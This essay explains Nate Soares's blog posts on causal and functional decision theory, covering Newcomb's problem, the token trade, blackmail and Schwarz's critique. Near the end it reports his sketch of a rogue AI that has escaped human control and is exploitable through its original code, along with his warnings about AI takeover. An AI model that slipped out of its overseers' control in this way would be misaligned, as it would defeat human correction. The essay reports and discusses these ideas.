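Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Soares explains it using the example of a fortune teller who really can read people's destinies from their palms. People with good palms mostly do well in life, so someone might consider surgery to improve theirs.

In his example, a good destiny is worth $100, a bad one is worth $10, the two are equally likely, and surgery costs $10. A follower of CDT works out the average payoff of having surgery and of not having it, each time holding fixed everything the choice doesn't cause, and picks the better option. Surgery leaves them with $90 or nothing, an average of $45. Without it they get $100 or $10, an average of $55, so they keep their palms as they are. The method works here because a palm carries information about destiny but doesn't control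 it.

### The token trade

Soares then describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players sit in separate rooms, each with a token worth $100 to them and $200 to the other player. Each decides, without communicating, whether to give their token to the other or keep it. Your winnings are as follows.

| | The other player gives | The other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $200 | $0 |
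| You keep | $300 | $100 |

Let p be the probability that the other player gives. Giving is worth 200p dollars on average, and keeping is worth 300p + 100(1 − p) = 200p + 100. Keeping is therefore better by $100 whatever p is. Two followers of CDT both keep their tokens and get $100 each, although they could have had $200 each if both had given.

Soares finds this unsatisfactory but doesn't argue against it, since anyone whose opponent is sure to keep should keep too. His main objection is to how CDT handles the "mirror token trade", in which you play against an exact copy of yourself. The copy will do whatever you do, so you will either both get $200 or both get $100. A follower of CDT still keeps the token. Their choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so they hold p fixed while comparing their options, and they get $100 instead of $200.

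One LessWrong commenter defended this, saying that they would be better off keeping the token whatever their clone did. Soares asked whether the commenter would pay $150 to write a program that outputs either "give" or "keep", have Soares run it against itself, and receive one copy's winnings. Another commenter pointed out that a follower of CDT would accept, write "give", and make a profit of $50, because writing the program causes both outputs. Soares agreed, and said he had meant to show that people who use CDT choose one thing when they write the program and another when they are in its position.

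### Newcomb's problem

*An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, the second of the three posts, covers the best-known case. An alien who has never mispredicted anyone offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both or only the opaque one. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the alien predicted that you would take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

A follower of CDT reasons that the alien has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both boxes must be worth $1,000 more. They take both and leave with $1,000, while people who take one box leave with $1 million. Soares thinks this is the same mistake as in the mirror token trade. Your choice can't cause the alien's prediction, but both depend on how you make decisions.

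Defenders of CDT reply that taking both boxes is rational and that the alien rewards irrational people. Soares accepts that a game can be unfair in this way. He imagines a host who checks which of two buttons your program will press, then pays $10 to everyone whose program presses the other one. You can't win that game. But anyone can win a million dollars from the alien by taking one box. If doing so isn't "reasonable", Soares would rather have a rule for people who want to succeed.

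That answer won't persuade a committed two-boxer, who already agrees that one-boxers end up richer. The two-boxer says that the one-boxers were offered better boxes and that each of them still left $1,000 behind. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a decision by what it adds once the boxes are full or by how well people who decide that way tend to do.

### Did Soares draw the diagram wrongly?

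Soares sets out each problem as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One commenter thought that his graph of the mirror token trade was faulty and that CDT was fine. The commenter would draw a single program with arrows to both players' decisions. Changing the program would then change both decisions, so CDT would recommend giving.

Another commenter objected that this treats a logical connection as a cause. If your copy were a light-year away, nothing you did now could affect what it did now, yet you would both still make the same choice. Soares was happy to use the procedure on a graph that includes such connections, but he thought that doing so went beyond a purely causal theory.

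So the dispute is partly about what to call the repaired theory. It also leaves open the practical question of how to decide which connections to draw. This is easy when the other player is an exact copy. When the other player is similar but not identical, or a predictor is right only most of the time, someone still has to work out how much one decision reveals about another, because redrawing the graph doesn't determine that.

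### Are Newcomblike problems the norm?

In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, posted on 24 September, Soares argues that most decisions involving other people have the same structure as these examples with perfect copies and an alien. CDT's failures would matter little if they were limited to such examples. A problem is Newcomblike if someone else's behaviour depends on information about how you decide. The information needn't be perfect, but what you leak must vary with how you are going to act.

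People constantly reveal information through their faces, posture, voices and habits. When Soares worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project. He tailored his pitch to what he thought would appeal to each lead, which in his terms put them in Newcomblike problems.

His main example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether they then act boldly or timidly. One who comes across as shy doesn't get it, and is also laughed at if they act boldly, which Soares values at minus $10. Once the interview has started, acting timidly can't leave the candidate worse off than acting boldly, and might save them $10. But in the example, people who are going to act timidly seem shy from the start, and people who are going to act boldly seem confident, so a candidate who acts timidly to avoid a $10 embarrassment loses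 the job.

This depends on what the interviewer is picking up. A LessWrong commenter described a terrorist who wants to get past airport security and so resolves not to attack this flight. The resolution helps only if the guards detect his plans, rather than his nerves or his general wish to bring down planes. Likewise, a candidate who seems shy by temperament will still seem shy after resolving to be bold, and will get laughed at. The way Soares sets up the example rules this out, and he has no evidence about how often it happens in real interviews.

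Repeated dealings could also explain much of everyday life without challenging CDT. Someone who cheats a business partner will lose future business, which is an ordinary causal reason to be honest. Soares accepts that reputation and a sense of honour may well have developed because people in small tribes kept meeting each other, but replies that they also help in one-off encounters. He disagrees "somewhat" with the claim that CDT handles the repeated cases well enough, but defers that argument.

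He needed to make it, because some of his examples look like repeated cases. He knows two unreliable people who blame bad luck for their failure to hold down jobs, and he thinks both would benefit from becoming trustworthy. They probably would, but CDT can also recommend becoming trustworthy, since being reliable this year would cause employers to treat them better next year.

Soares also concedes that in many Newcomblike situations the leaked information affects the payoffs too little to matter. So his title may well be true, but that doesn't mean CDT often gives people bad advice.

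### Functional Decision Theory and its critics

Soares and Yudkowsky later worked on a replacement in the paper "Functional Decision Theory". Wolfgang Schwarz, who also works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and Schwarz published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

As Schwarz explains it, a follower of CDT asks what would happen if they chose an option, while a follower of functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if FDT recommended it. In the mirror token trade, a different recommendation would also change the copy's choice, so the FDT follower gives away their token. In Newcomb's problem, it would change the alien's prediction, so they take one box.

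Schwarz thinks FDT gives insane advice about blackmail. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain never to face such a threat again. FDT tells them to refuse, because blackmailers tend not to threaten people they expect to refuse. Schwarz answers that the threat has already arrived, so it is too late to avoid it. He admits that he can't prove this to somebody who disagrees.

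One reader objected that the case could never arise, because a blackmailer who predicted perfectly would never threaten a follower of FDT. Schwarz replied that he meant a blackmailer who is very reliable but sometimes wrong. Followers of FDT would then rarely be threatened, but the few who were would be ruined for refusing to pay a dollar. FDT looks better than CDT if one counts everybody who might have been a target, but worse if one counts only the people who have to respond to a threat.

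In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares distinguishes himself, with all his memories and sensations, from the procedure he uses to make a simple decision. A predictor may already have run that procedure, so the procedure's output can affect events before he acts. This explains how FDT could work without anything travelling back in time, but a person facing ruin may still ask why they should care about the procedure more than about themselves.

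Schwarz also raised a technical objection. FDT is a mathematical function, so asking what would happen if it gave a different answer means supposing that something mathematically false is true. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. According to Schwarz, the paper describes this as its main open question. The gap is serious for anyone who wants to build a machine that uses the theory, because nobody has said how to calculate the theory's central step.

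He would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. In the token trade, for example, if each player values the other's money as much as their own, giving is worth 400p + 300(1 − p), or 300 + 100p. Keeping is worth 300p + 200(1 − p), or 200 + 100p. Giving is then always better by $100, without any change to CDT. Soares had made a similar point in 2014, when he wrote that people's sense of honour and fairness alters the payoffs.

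Schwarz seems to have the better argument about ordinary human life. His agent would still take both of the alien's boxes, but he says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. They could arise more often for an AI, the case Soares cared about most, because people can read or copy its code.

### What the blog says about AI

Soares gives AI as his main reason for studying decision theory. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, he says that he wants to learn how to build a machine intelligence that "reliably reasons well", and that if existing theories are broken, people should find out early.

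In the LessWrong comments, he sketched part of the missing argument about AI. An AI using CDT that expected to meet Newcomb's alien next week would rewrite itself now to take one box, because the rewrite would cause a more favorable prediction. But if the alien had already made its prediction, the AI would see nothing to gain from the change. It would therefore stay vulnerable in any game that began before it rewrote itself, and someone with a copy of its original code could exploit this, perhaps through blackmail. Soares suggested a short story in which humans hunt for a rogue AI's original code to regain control of the AI. He said that his sketch was not yet a strong argument and that the full version would take several more posts.

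The closest thing to those posts is probably a talk he gave at Purdue University on 18 September 2014, which he had said would cover the same material. In the abstract of *Why Ain't You Rich?* (Soares, 2014), he asks whether there is a formal theory of rationality that people would want a superintelligence to use. MIRI's *Nate Soares' talk* (2014) offered the slides, a video and a transcript.

Otherwise, AI is mostly in the background, with brief mentions in posts such as the introduction and *On caring*. No post seems to make the case for AI risk in its own right. A copy of *On caring* saved in August 2025 has a banner inviting readers to preorder Soares's book, which does make that case.

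### Where Soares wrote about AI instead

Soares published his technical work through MIRI. When he spoke at Purdue University, its *Dawn or Doom* listed his research topics as decision theory, goal stability, value loading and corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. He also wrote "A Guide to MIRI's Research", which MIRI recommended to people who wanted to know what to study.

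Soares published his arguments for a wider audience mainly on LessWrong and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a LessWrong post quoted by a commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, he says it is "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because the technical problem is extraordinarily hard. He considers it a normal scientific problem, perhaps somewhat trickier than most. His critics often question how fast he expects AI to advance. One commenter on *The problem*, a 2025 essay he co-wrote, thought three years of work on near-human systems would make it much harder to say whether AI would take over.

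Soares has since become much better known for these warnings than for anything on the blog. In September 2026, he wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. The following month, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he saw a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left. He doesn't think this is inevitable, and he wants governments to treat rogue superintelligence as at least as serious a threat as nuclear weapons.
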